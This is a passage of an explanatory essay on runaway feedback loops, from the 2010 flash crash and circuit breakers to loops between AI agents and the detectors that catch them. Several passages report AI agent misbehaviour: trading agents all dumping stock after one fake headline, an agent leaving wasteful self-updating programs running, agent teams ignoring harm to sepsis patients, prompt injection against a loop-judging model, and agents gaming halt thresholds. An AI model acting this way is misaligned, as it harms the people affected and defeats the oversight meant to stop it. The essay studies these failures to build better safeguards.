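| about 2:52 | The program finishes its sale. |
| 3:08 | The futures price is nearly back to its level before the drop. |

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,600 a minute. At that rate, it could have used up all the remaining buy orders by itself in under half a minute. The futures fell nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause.

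The pause was automatic. Many traders place stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software stopped trading if a chain of these orders would have moved the price by more than six index points. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange carried none of them out. It then held an auction to find a starting price.

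This pause covered only the futures. In the stock market, falling prices set off stop orders from small investors when few buyers were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some buyers paid far too much, including almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. More than three minutes after futures trading had resumed, Accenture's shares fell to one cent.

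### The dispute over the cause

On the day the regulators published their report, CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, objected to the focus on one customer's order. It said that the order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the customer accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It also said that more than half of the order went through while prices were rising.

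CME Group had an interest in defending its own market, but the regulators' figures support the last point. According to those figures, the program sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in about seven minutes afterwards. It was selling roughly twice as fast after the pause, yet the price rose. The order alone therefore can't explain the crash, and the supply of buyers must have mattered at least as much.

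The percentages of volume are less convincing because much of the volume consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, which makes any single seller look small. Kirilenko and colleagues, who could see every account's trades, instead compared the fund company's order with how much intermediaries were willing to hold. The 16 high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. By 2:45, the fund company had sold enough to account for that whole gap.

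The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share of the new volume would be 4.5%, close to CME Group's figure of 5%. This suggests that in the worst minutes the program was following a surge in trading that came mostly from others.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in high-frequency traders' holdings with changes in price, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three days before. The programs kept trading in their usual way, which included selling when their holdings grew too large. Prices fell considerably further as they sold those 2,000 contracts. The slower market makers kept their contracts until after the pause. The researchers don't claim to show causation. Their paper also isn't independent support for the regulators' account, which drew on an early version of it.

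Other critics doubted that the fund company's program had pushed the price at all. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never submitted orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the fund company's own data, found that about half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which do execute this way.

Menkveld and Yueshen think the crucial failure was in arbitrage. Normally, when a large seller pushes down the price in one market, other traders buy there and sell the equivalent in another, which connects the seller to buyers in other markets. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices for the same thing on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart seconds before the crash. If arbitrage had weakened, the seller was relying only on buyers in its own market. The published paper,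 *The Flash Crash*, calls this evidence suggestive. The arbitrage explanation fits well with the regulators' account because it helps explain why this order did so much damage when an earlier one of similar size had not.

In April 2015 the American authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London. CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply and demand. His program kept four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so almost none executed. On 6 May 2010 it changed its orders more than 81,000 times. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book, the list of all waiting orders.

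Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. According to CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book. The admission concerns the conditions before the crash, not its cause. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, just before the steepest fall began.

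In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the accusation that Navinder Sarao caused the 2010 crash, using a millisecond-level record of the whole order book. Sell orders did pile up in the hour before the crash, but they were far from the current price, and orders that far away had little or no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and even less likely that he could have foreseen it. They can't rule out that some program left the market because of the distant orders, since nobody outside the trading firms knows what their programs did.

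On this evidence, the best explanation is still that a large order in a nervous market caused the crash and high-frequency traders amplified it by reselling. Sarao was at most a minor contributor. These roles can't be tested directly, because nobody can rerun the afternoon with one of the factors removed.

It's also uncertain whether the five-second pause ended the crash. CME Group and the regulators believed it did, because it gave buyers time to enter orders, and the timing fits. But Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500, also changed at almost the same moment. The reports had been increasingly delayed since about the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, they were labeled as late, and the recovery began immediately. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and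 colleagues call this idea preliminary and note that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery.

### Halts for markets and for single stocks

Exchanges can halt trading at two levels, the broader of which is a market-wide circuit breaker that covers every stock at once. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), the American financial industry adopted one in 1988, after the Dow fell by 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Before 2020, the breaker halted trading only once, on 27 October 1997. It therefore did not halt trading on 6 May 2010, although stocks were at one point 9–10% below their opening level.

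The United States has since lowered the thresholds for halting trading. According to JD Supra, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. A fall like the one in 2010 would probably cross the 7% threshold.

The other kind of halt covers one stock. Limit Up-Limit Down, a rule introduced after the flash crash, sets a price band around each stock's average price over the last five minutes, usually 5% in either direction for large stocks. Exchanges refuse trades outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. With a 5% band around $39.98, nobody could have sold Accenture for less than $37.98.

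Halts of this kind can trigger one another. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after fears about China's economy prompted a worldwide sell-off, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 327 funds and similar products, an average of about four halts each, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. These products trade like shares but hold a basket of other securities, and traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket.

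That morning, traders often couldn't calculate the value of the stocks in the funds. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange had kept nearly half of those stocks from trading at the opening. Without those prices, traders couldn't keep the funds from falling far and fast enough to trigger their own halts. The missing prices can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, and its stocks trade on a different exchange.

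### China in January 2016 and the United States in March 2020

At the start of 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with two thresholds. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% and trading paused. Soon after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%. On Thursday the index hit both thresholds again, so quickly that the market was open for only about 15 minutes in total. The regulator withdrew the circuit breaker that evening, after four days.

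Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market, made prices slower to reflect the available information, and contributed to volatility and speculation. Individual investors dominate the Chinese market, so the results may not apply fully to markets where most traders are institutions or programs.

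The American breaker had its first serious test four years later. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. Prices never reached the second threshold, which was six percentage points below the first, compared with two in China. The wider gap left far more room for trading after the first halt.

The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body with reason to favor its members' safeguards, found that after these halts, returns on average became steadier, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that immediately after trading resumed, however, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and the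 study still concludes that the halts helped. It also found that exchanges reopened the same stocks at noticeably different times, a mismatch similar to the one between futures and shares in 2010.

Trading halts also had less to fix in March 2020 than in 2010. No news justified such a large drop in 2010, and prices recovered within minutes. In 2020 the bad news was real, and stopping trade could not change it. MIT Sloan recounts that Hui Chen of MIT, who studies circuit breakers, wondered at the time whether the market needed to pause so often during a major economic shock.

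### The rush before a halt

An investor who expects a trading halt may act before it begins. Suppose an investor needs cash today and would normally sell some shares gradually over the next two hours. The index is down 6%, and at 7% the market will close until tomorrow. The investor sells all of those shares at once, accepting a slightly worse price because waiting could mean not selling at all. If enough investors sell early to avoid the halt, their sales push the decline to 7% and trigger it.

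A circuit breaker can draw prices toward the threshold that triggers a halt, which economists call the magnet effect. Merton Miller suggested the possibility in 1989, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled it mathematically in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a breaker to the same market without one. As prices near the threshold, volatility and trading activity rise sharply, which makes a halt more likely, and the paper presents market data that support these predictions. An early draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) notes that prices are more likely to reach the threshold in a market with a breaker than in one without. Investors may end up better or worse off overall.

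Theoretical arguments also support halts. In models by Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, well-informed buyers stay away from a fast-moving market because they can't tell what price they will get. A halt lets them see how many others want to sell before they enter their own orders. Ananth Madhavan recommended that a troubled market switch from continuous trading to periodic auctions, because a complete halt deprives traders of the information in prices. The five-second pause in 2010 resembled this, because traders could keep submitting orders and the exchange reopened with an auction.

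*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found inconsistent evidence for the effect. Market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers study limits on single stocks, and many early studies used daily prices, which can't show a rush in the last few minutes before a limit is hit. It is also hard to distinguish the magnet effect from momentum. Prices close to a threshold have usually fallen fast for some reason, which may push them further with or without a breaker.

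The federation's data from March 2020 are evidence against the magnet effect, since traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. But on three of the four days with halts, the index was down 7% within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for anyone to rush. Traders also have less reason to hurry before a short halt than before a closure. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found evidence for the effect in stocks that hit their own upper price limits while the wider market was collapsing. By one measure, the pull of these limits grew sixfold as the index came within 3% of the threshold for a market-wide halt. The sample was small, but the result suggests that market-wide halts and price limits on individual stocks can strengthen each other's pull.

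The magnet effect is plausible and probably strongest when a halt is long and easy to predict. China's circuit breaker met both conditions on its second day of use, because traders had seen on Monday that the market could close minutes after the first pause.

### A cascade in crypto markets

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many exchanges that have no common circuit breaker. Many traders borrow to make larger bets. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%. To protect itself, the exchange runs a program that closes the position shortly before that point by selling the bitcoin at whatever price it can get.

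These forced sales can form a loop, as stop orders can. Suppose bad news takes a coin from $100 to $95, and at $95 the exchange has to close one group of positions. Those sales push the price to $92, where the exchange has to close the next group, which pushes the price to $89. Each closure follows the exchange's rules. If the traders had not borrowed, the price might have stayed at $95.

On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, automatic liquidation programs on cryptocurrency exchanges closed positions worth about $19 billion within a day. That sum includes borrowed money, so it is much larger than what traders lost. It also doesn't measure how much of the fall in prices came from the feedback loop rather than the news. Pausing trading on all exchanges at once might have helped by giving traders time to add money to their accounts, but it would also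 have trapped those who wanted to sell. Competing exchanges in many countries would have had to agree to it.

### Trading agents that run on language models

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules about volume, price and holdings. A language-model agent can also read the news, and many such agents may read the same story with the same model. By September 2026, agents were trading in more than 150,000 accounts at the brokerage Robinhood. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested what might happen if many such agents reacted alike.

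In the first test, three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) each held a stock position. All three sold everything after reading a single fake headline. They did the same after reading the false press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. People fell for that release too, and the agents were distinctive mainly because they were all fooled in the same way.

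Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions as these models into a simulated stock market. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within a single decision cycle. In another test, with no attacker, they simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010. Adding 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

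The Limit Up-Limit Down pause never triggered in the 300 runs with a headline. One likely reason is that the rule waits 15 seconds before pausing trading, which suits a price that stays at the edge of its band better than a single burst of orders. Two other limits, both outside the model, did remove both effects. One immediately froze the agents' orders, and the other set a fixed limit on losses. Real traders would probably react to these crashes in ways that simulated ones don't, so the exact figure of 400 agents means little for an actual stock. The ordering of the remedies is more informative, because the successful ones acted before the orders reached the market.

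Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that could stop trading without waiting for the model's answer. Seven had public code, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. This is less alarming than it sounds because none of the code could place real orders either. A company that builds on one of these designs has to write that part itself and could add limits then. But in a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, 72% of American banks lacked an off switch for AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures.

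Automatic loss limits can make a fall worse if they work by selling, as small investors' stop orders did in 2010. A limit that blocks an agent's next order can't add to the selling, although it may leave the agent's owner stuck with a falling stock.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily add independent opinions. Wang and Saxena cite a measurement in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the usual formula for averaging correlated estimates, the correlation between any two of them was roughly 0.68. Wang and Saxena also describe work by Ross and colleagues, in which language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced a stock together. More capable models acted more alike, so better models may not solve the problem. If the models are right more often, more money could even be staked on the errors they do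 share.

### Pauses for markets of AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues treat the flash crash as a warning for future markets in which AI agents trade services, data and computing power with one another. They expect these agents to negotiate far faster than people can follow. If such a market emerges by accident and has many connections to the ordinary economy, a crash inside it could cause widespread financial harm outside it.

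*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), also by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes circuit breakers for these markets. Price swings could trigger them, as on a stock exchange, but so could a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools. The system might first raise transaction costs for the fastest agents or limit how often they can act. In the worst case, it would pause everything except essential activity. After any halt, the anomaly would be analyzed, and full operation would resume only once it had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

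The graded response would avoid some of the harm of an all-or-nothing halt, because an agent has less reason to rush when it expects to be slowed slightly rather than stopped. But a trigger based on rising activity would miss a loop that runs at a steady rate, such as the one between the formatter and the restorer. Agents that can read the thresholds might also learn to act just before a halt or to stay just below the trigger. Nobody has measured a magnet effect among language-model agents.

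The biggest difference from stock exchanges is the condition for resuming, since an exchange halt normally ends when the time is up. A timed pause works if something changes while it lasts. During the five-second pause in 2010, traders outside the loop could enter buy orders, so the selling program met new buyers when the futures market reopened. Hardly anyone could have studied the situation in that time, so much of the new buying probably came from other programs with different rules, or from people who had already decided what price they would pay.

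A code repository has no outsiders looking for a bargain who might step in during a halt. If GitHub paused the formatter and the restorer for five seconds, or even an hour, the file's indentation would still be wrong for one of them afterwards, and the loop would resume. The developer who set off the Gemini CLI label loop was asleep, so a 15-minute halt at midnight would have prevented only 15 minutes of notifications. A circuit breaker in a repository or chat channel would have to stay open until someone closed it, and it would also block everyone else's useful automation behind it.

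## Why agents often fail to notice the loop they are in

There are six reasons to expect agents to miss a loop or carry on regardless. Any one can be enough to keep a loop going, though each has exceptions. Agents do sometimes notice a loop and stop, as Flux did when it ended the conversation with its supposed copy after about six minutes, without help. If agents did this reliably, a repository or chat channel would rarely need a halt that stays in force until someone lifts it.

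### An agent sees its own inputs, not the whole path

The formatter receives a push and a set of files, and nothing in either shows that the formatter's own last commit led to the push. A person who compared the two bots' settings would find the loop in a minute, but neither bot has access to both sets of settings.

The same boundary can hide loops from researchers who classify agent failures. Cemri and colleagues (2025) built the best-known classification in *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. One is step repetition, in which an agent repeats earlier steps without making progress. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) argues that this category assumes a shared process and does not arise when each agent holds its own context. Such agents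 can still loop, but each run of the formatter contains a single fix, so someone labelling the runs one at a time would find no repeated step.

The environment often holds a record that the agents lack. The repository's history lists all 1,440 commits, and anyone in a chat channel can scroll up. An agent with read access could check this record if its instructions or its own judgement led it to. It would then have to work out whether one agent's commits were causing the other's, because the history shows only that the restorer committed a minute after the formatter. It would also have to judge whether the pattern was a problem, since most reverts between bots on Wikipedia turned out to be maintenance.

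### Many agents start each run without memory of earlier runs

Every push starts a new run of the formatter bot, and the run ends once the bot has committed its changes. The bot keeps no state between runs, so it handles the thousandth run the same way as the first.

OpenClaw, the program that ran Ash and Flux, has a loop detector with the same gap. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* explains that when the detector can tell runs apart, it counts repeated calls only within a single run, so that old counts don't carry over into scheduled runs. This suits an agent that checks an inbox every half hour, which should make the same call each time. But if every round of a loop starts a new run, the count resets each round.

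Memory alone doesn't prevent loops. HurumoAI's agents had complete records of what they had said and still kept planning their outing. A lack of memory helps explain loops in which a trigger keeps restarting the agents, but not loops in which the agents can see the whole conversation.

### An agent may not recognise its own or another bot's output

Flux mistook its own messages for those of a copy of itself. A bot that uses a person's access token appears under that person's name. In *Bug Loop with Gemini Model*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains that a Gemini model kept replying to its own messages without new input. This is weak evidence because the complaint doesn't establish whether the model or the software around it was at fault.

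Platforms can solve part of the problem by marking automated accounts, and Claude Code's action uses this marking to refuse bots. But an agent also has to detect that the other bot was reacting to it, which an account type doesn't show. In the Gemini CLI loop, the workflow that restored labels checked who had removed them, but it treated the project's own bot as an outsider.

### A search for exact repeats misses varied output

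Because a model rarely words its output the same way twice, many detectors instead compare the name of each tool it calls and the inputs it gives that tool. *LoopDetector*, part of the agent-building framework AG2, warns after three identical calls in a row.

If each call in a loop has a 50% chance of exactly matching the one before, the warning comes after 7 calls on average. If the chance is 5%, it comes after about 420.

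Developers can make loops easier to detect by removing differences that don't matter. For example, vtcode-core treats several ways of writing the same folder as one and merges alternative names for the same setting, so a model's switching between them doesn't hide the repetition. This works for commands, but not for two agents that thank each other in new words each time, because the wording is the content of their messages. Fixed-rule bots usually repeat themselves exactly, so this difficulty mostly concerns language-model agents.

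### Useful iteration looks the same from inside

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' classification of failures to agents that investigate. Step repetition was the most common failure for every model, but for Gemini 3 Flash it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. A rule that stopped this model at its first repeated step would have ended a larger share of its successful runs than of its failed ones.

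The paper also lists prevalence rates of 15.7% for step repetition and 12.4% for failing to recognise when a task is complete. These are probably percentages of all recorded failures rather than of runs, since repetition was far more common than 15.7% in Gemini's runs.

Repeated results are a better sign of a loop than repeated actions. An agent that runs the same test ten times and gets a different error each time may be fixing one bug after another. Getting the same error every time suggests that it is stuck, but an agent checking on a slow build also gets the same answer until the build finishes.

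### Noticing does not ensure stopping

Ash correctly predicted that its self-updating files would waste resources, yet left the programs running. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the gap between noticing a problem and acting on it, although it wasn't about loops. It compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. The agents in a team had separate contexts and exchanged information only through messages or shared files.

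In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how many cases to miss. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

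A language model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than single agents did. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The agents tended to keep to their assigned parts even when they saw harm they would have dealt with if working alone.

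Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Accounting for whether anyone tested the program reduces the gap to 18 points. Also accounting for whether anyone discovered harm reduces it to 17, and adding whether anyone attempted a fix reduces it to 4. This suggests that more than half of the gap arose after testing and discovery, at the step of attempting a fix.

This breakdown depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the three behaviours. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. In a second task, building a news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

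Loops between agents create similar conditions, because each agent's own task is going well and the harm falls outside every agent's task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably solve the problem. The most reliable remedy combined a document setting out the safety goals with a safety lead, one agent assigned to check the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Someone who owns several agents could similarly appoint one to watch for loops. When the agents belong to different people, nobody may be able to appoint one.

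Even if an agent withdraws, the loop may continue. In the five-agent channel with a reply probability of 0.3, one agent's silence lowers R from 1.2 to 0.9, and every thread eventually dies out. In a channel of 21 such agents, it lowers R only from 6 to 5.7.

### What a check of the rules can prove

Someone who knows all the triggers could look for loops before switching the agents on. Database researchers studied this problem in the 1990s, because databases can contain rules that run automatically when data changes. *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* (Lee and Ling, 1999) gives an example with two payroll rules. One raises an employee's salary whenever the allowance rises, and the other raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whose salary rises. A single pay rise in that department would make the two rules trigger each other indefinitely.

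Whether a set of triggering rules always stops is undecidable, which means that no procedure can give the right answer for every set. Rules that can read and write unlimited data can run any computer program, so a procedure that worked for every set of rules could also determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

A checker can still be useful even if it can't determine for every set of rules whether they will stop triggering one another. *On the Decidability of the Termination Problem of Active Database Systems* (Bailey, Dong and Rammamohanarao, 2004) shows which restrictions on the rules make this question answerable. Some of the answerable cases are practical, such as rules that repair missing references between tables. The question is also easier to answer for one particular starting state. *Handling Termination in a Logical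 Language for Active Rules* (Ludäscher and Lausen) shows that, for a rule language called Statelog, termination is undecidable across all databases but decidable for a given one, although the calculation may take impractically long.

The simplest useful test is to draw a triggering graph, with a dot for each rule and an arrow from one rule to another if the first rule's action can cause the event that starts the second. If no path along the arrows returns to its start, the rules must stop, because no chain can use the same rule twice. *Behavior Of Database Production Rules* (Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein, 1992) presents methods for analysing arbitrary sets of rules in this way. When these methods can't guarantee that the rules stop, they identify the rules responsible.

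A cycle in the graph, on the other hand, proves nothing. Lee and Ling describe three rules that form a cycle but can never complete it. Their conditions can be restated for a help desk where three agents handle tickets with a priority from 0 to 10:

1. When a ticket with a priority above 1 is open again, the assigner assigns it to someone.
2. When a ticket with a priority above 5 has a new assignee, the escalator escalates it.
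3. When an escalated ticket has a priority below 1, the reopener reopens it.

The arrows run from the assigner to the escalator, on to the reopener and back to the assigner. But no ticket can have a priority both above 5 and below 1, so if none of the agents changes the priority, no ticket can go all the way round. Changing only the reopener's rule leads to very different outcomes with the same graph:

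| The reopener's rule | After a person reopens a ticket with priority 7 |
|---|---|
| Reopen if the priority is below 1 | The agents assign and escalate it, then stop. |
| Reopen always, and lower the priority by 1 | The ticket goes round twice, and the agents stop after assigning it at priority 5. |
| Reopen always | The ticket goes round for ever. |

To tell these cases apart, a checker has to examine the rules' conditions as well as the arrows between rules. Baralis and Widom did this in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* by calculating how one rule's action can change the result of another's condition. Lee and Ling went further and looked for cycles that can repeat only a limited number of times. Such cycles are often deliberate, since rules may naturally activate one another until the data meets some condition, as Debray and Hickey point out in *Constraint-Based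 Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules*.

A triggering graph would have revealed the Gemini CLI label loop before it started, because one developer had both rules. The test is harder to apply to language-model agents, which have no written condition to examine. A safe graph would need an arrow for everything an agent has permission to do. An agent that can comment, push and change labels would then have arrows to almost everything, so nearly every project's graph would contain a cycle.

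### Scanning agents' code

Hou and colleagues' scanner, IAL-Scan, uses a similar idea to find loops in an agent program that have no effective limit. It first translates a project's code into a list of model calls, tool calls, stored data, loops and limits. It then links these in a graph, including the connections that a framework makes automatically, such as passing a model's request to a tool. Finally, it looks for paths that return to their starting point and checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

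This produced 340 candidates across all the projects. A language model narrowed them to 74 reports, and Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of these, giving the scanner a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms all involved loops with effective limits that were hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

Precision doesn't measure how many loops the scanner missed. The researchers found seven failures the scanner had missed by checking extra reports from two other methods, but they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not on the other 6,285. The model that narrows down the candidates also gives different results from run to run. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

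The comparison gives some idea of how well language models find loops by reading code. A coding agent with access to the whole project found 50 of the 68 failures, although it hit a time limit or an error in 75 projects. The same model found only 23 when it read the files one by one. Limits on how much of the code it received explain part of that shortfall, but a loop that runs through several files is also hard to spot in any one of them.

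IAL-Scan deliberately excludes loops in which the lack of progress depends on the meaning of what the agents write and isn't visible in the code. For example, it would not report two agents that confirm each other's plans until they reach a limit of 500 turns. It also examines one project at a time, so it would miss a loop between a formatter in one project and a restorer in another.

### Detectors that watch an agent at work

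Other tools check for repetition while an agent is running, but their designers disagree about how much is too much. One agent program, in its source file *loop_detection.go*, checks for any tool call that appears more than five times in the last ten steps.

| Detector | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 3 identical calls in a row | Warning |
| *loop_detection.go* | The same call more than 5 times in 10 steps | Flags a loop |
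| OpenClaw | 10 repeats | Warning |
| OpenClaw | 20 repeats without progress | Blocks the pattern |
| Gemini CLI's model-based check | From turn 40, then every 10 turns by default | A model judges whether the agent is stuck |

OpenClaw blocks a repeated call only if the result is also the same, ignoring details that always change, such as how long a command took. It also looks for an agent alternating between two calls without progress. But its main detector is off by default, which leaves only a narrower guard active. After the program has shortened an overlong conversation, this guard aborts the run if the agent makes the same call with the same result three times.

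Google (2025) describes the loop detector in Gemini CLI's code as monitoring both repeated tool calls and repeated sentences. According to the comments in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, which imitates this approach, the model gets a message telling it to take a step back when identical calls are first detected. The program stops the agent only at the second detection, after the model has ignored the message.

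To catch loops that don't repeat exactly, Gemini CLI asks a language model to judge the recent turns. This check used to mistake useful work for loops, for example when an agent added the same header to many files. SandyTao520 (2026) explains in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* that the judging model had not received the user's original request, so it couldn't tell a batch job from a stuck agent. It also hadn't been told to compare which files the tool calls involved.

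A change merged on 2 March 2026 corrected both faults. It also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40, and the default interval from 3 turns to 10. Checking less often reduces false alarms, but an agent that starts repeating itself in varied wording at turn 5 can continue for another 35 turns before the first check. The change also introduced a risk, flagged by an automated reviewer, that the user's request could contain instructions aimed at the judging model. The developers responded by marking where the request begins and ends.

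Some developers expect better models to make such detectors unnecessary. OpenClaw's documentation recommends turning on the main detector for smaller models and says flagship models rarely need it. According to comments in koda_core's file, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection at all because they rely on the model. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* gives this view some support, reporting 86 instances of step repetition for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash.

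But that evidence concerns agents that get stuck on their own. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all the failures they found in groups, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the gap between teams and single agents was not consistently smaller for more capable models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task and the smallest, about 3 points, in the recommender task.

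### Comparing states of the environment

A detector can also watch the shared environment instead of the agents. The studies of Wikipedia bots did this in retrospect, using fingerprints of page versions. In the formatter's repository, the same method would show at 9:02 that the file was identical to the 9:00 version. The method works regardless of how many programs are involved, who owns them or whether they keep any memory of past events.

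With fixed-rule bots, a repeated state can prove that a loop will never end by itself, provided the state includes everything that affects the bots. The same state must then lead to the same next step, so the sequence repeats. In practice, something nearly always differs, such as the time or the length of the history. The detector has to ignore those differences, so a repeat is only strong evidence that the loop won't end. The evidence is weaker with language-model agents, since they may respond differently the next time.

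Checking whether a state has occurred before misses loops that never return to an earlier state. The Amazon sellers' prices were different every day, and two agents that keep rewording the same sentence may never produce the same text twice. The check also raises false alarms when a state returns for good reasons, such as when editors and bots regularly clear the Wikipedia page for reporting vandals. If every revert between Wikipedia bots had set off an alarm, nearly all the alarms would have been false.

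Waiting for more repeats helps because very few of those reverts were part of longer exchanges on the same article. An alarm set to go off the third time the file returned to the developer's version would go off at 9:06, after six commits by the bots instead of 1,440.

### False alarms and misses

How sensitive a detector should be depends on what each kind of error costs. If restarting a healthy run that the detector has stopped takes $10 of someone's time, and letting a loop run until morning costs $200, the detector should stop any run with more than about a 5% chance of being a loop (10/210). If the detector instead sends the agent a message that costs 10 cents, and half of the looping agents heed it, the message is worth sending when the chance of a loop is above about 0.1%. This is a good reason to begin with a warning, as Gemini CLI and OpenClaw do, and to require more evidence before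 stopping the agent.

A loop detector is also less useful when loops are rare. If 1 in 100 runs is a loop, a detector that catches 90% of loops but also stops 5% of healthy runs will stop 90 loops and 495 healthy runs in every 10,000. It saves up to $18,000 and wastes $4,950, so it is worth having even though 85% of its alarms are false. An owner who is tired of restarting healthy runs may still switch it off. If only 1 in 1,000 runs is a loop, the same detector saves at most $1,800 and wastes about $5,000.

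Leaving a detector off can therefore be reasonable for an agent that rarely gets stuck, as long as a missed loop costs no more than $200. That figure assumes that someone checks on the agent in the morning. Nobody noticed the loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot for two and a half years, and a loop that makes one paid model call every minute would make about 1.3 million calls in that time.

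## Limits on how far one event can spread

A hop limit caps how many steps a chain of events may take from its first cause. Unlike a loop detector, it doesn't have to classify repeated activity as useful or not, which detectors sometimes do incorrectly. Under a limit of 16, the formatter and the restorer would have stopped at 9:16, after 16 commits instead of 1,440.

The hard part is keeping count. To number the push at 9:03 as 3, either the formatter or GitHub would need a record that the restorer's push at 9:02 had caused it. An event's provenance is the record of which agent and which earlier event caused it. If any step in the chain drops this record, the count restarts from zero.

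### Packets and mail

Each packet of data sent over the internet carries a time-to-live counter. As Pan, Ascheman and Rossow explain in *Loopy Hell(ow)* (2024), every router that forwards a packet lowers the counter by one, and routers discard packets whose counter has reached 0. If two misconfigured routers keep sending a packet back to each other, it makes at most 255 hops, the highest number the counter can hold, even if neither router detects the loop.

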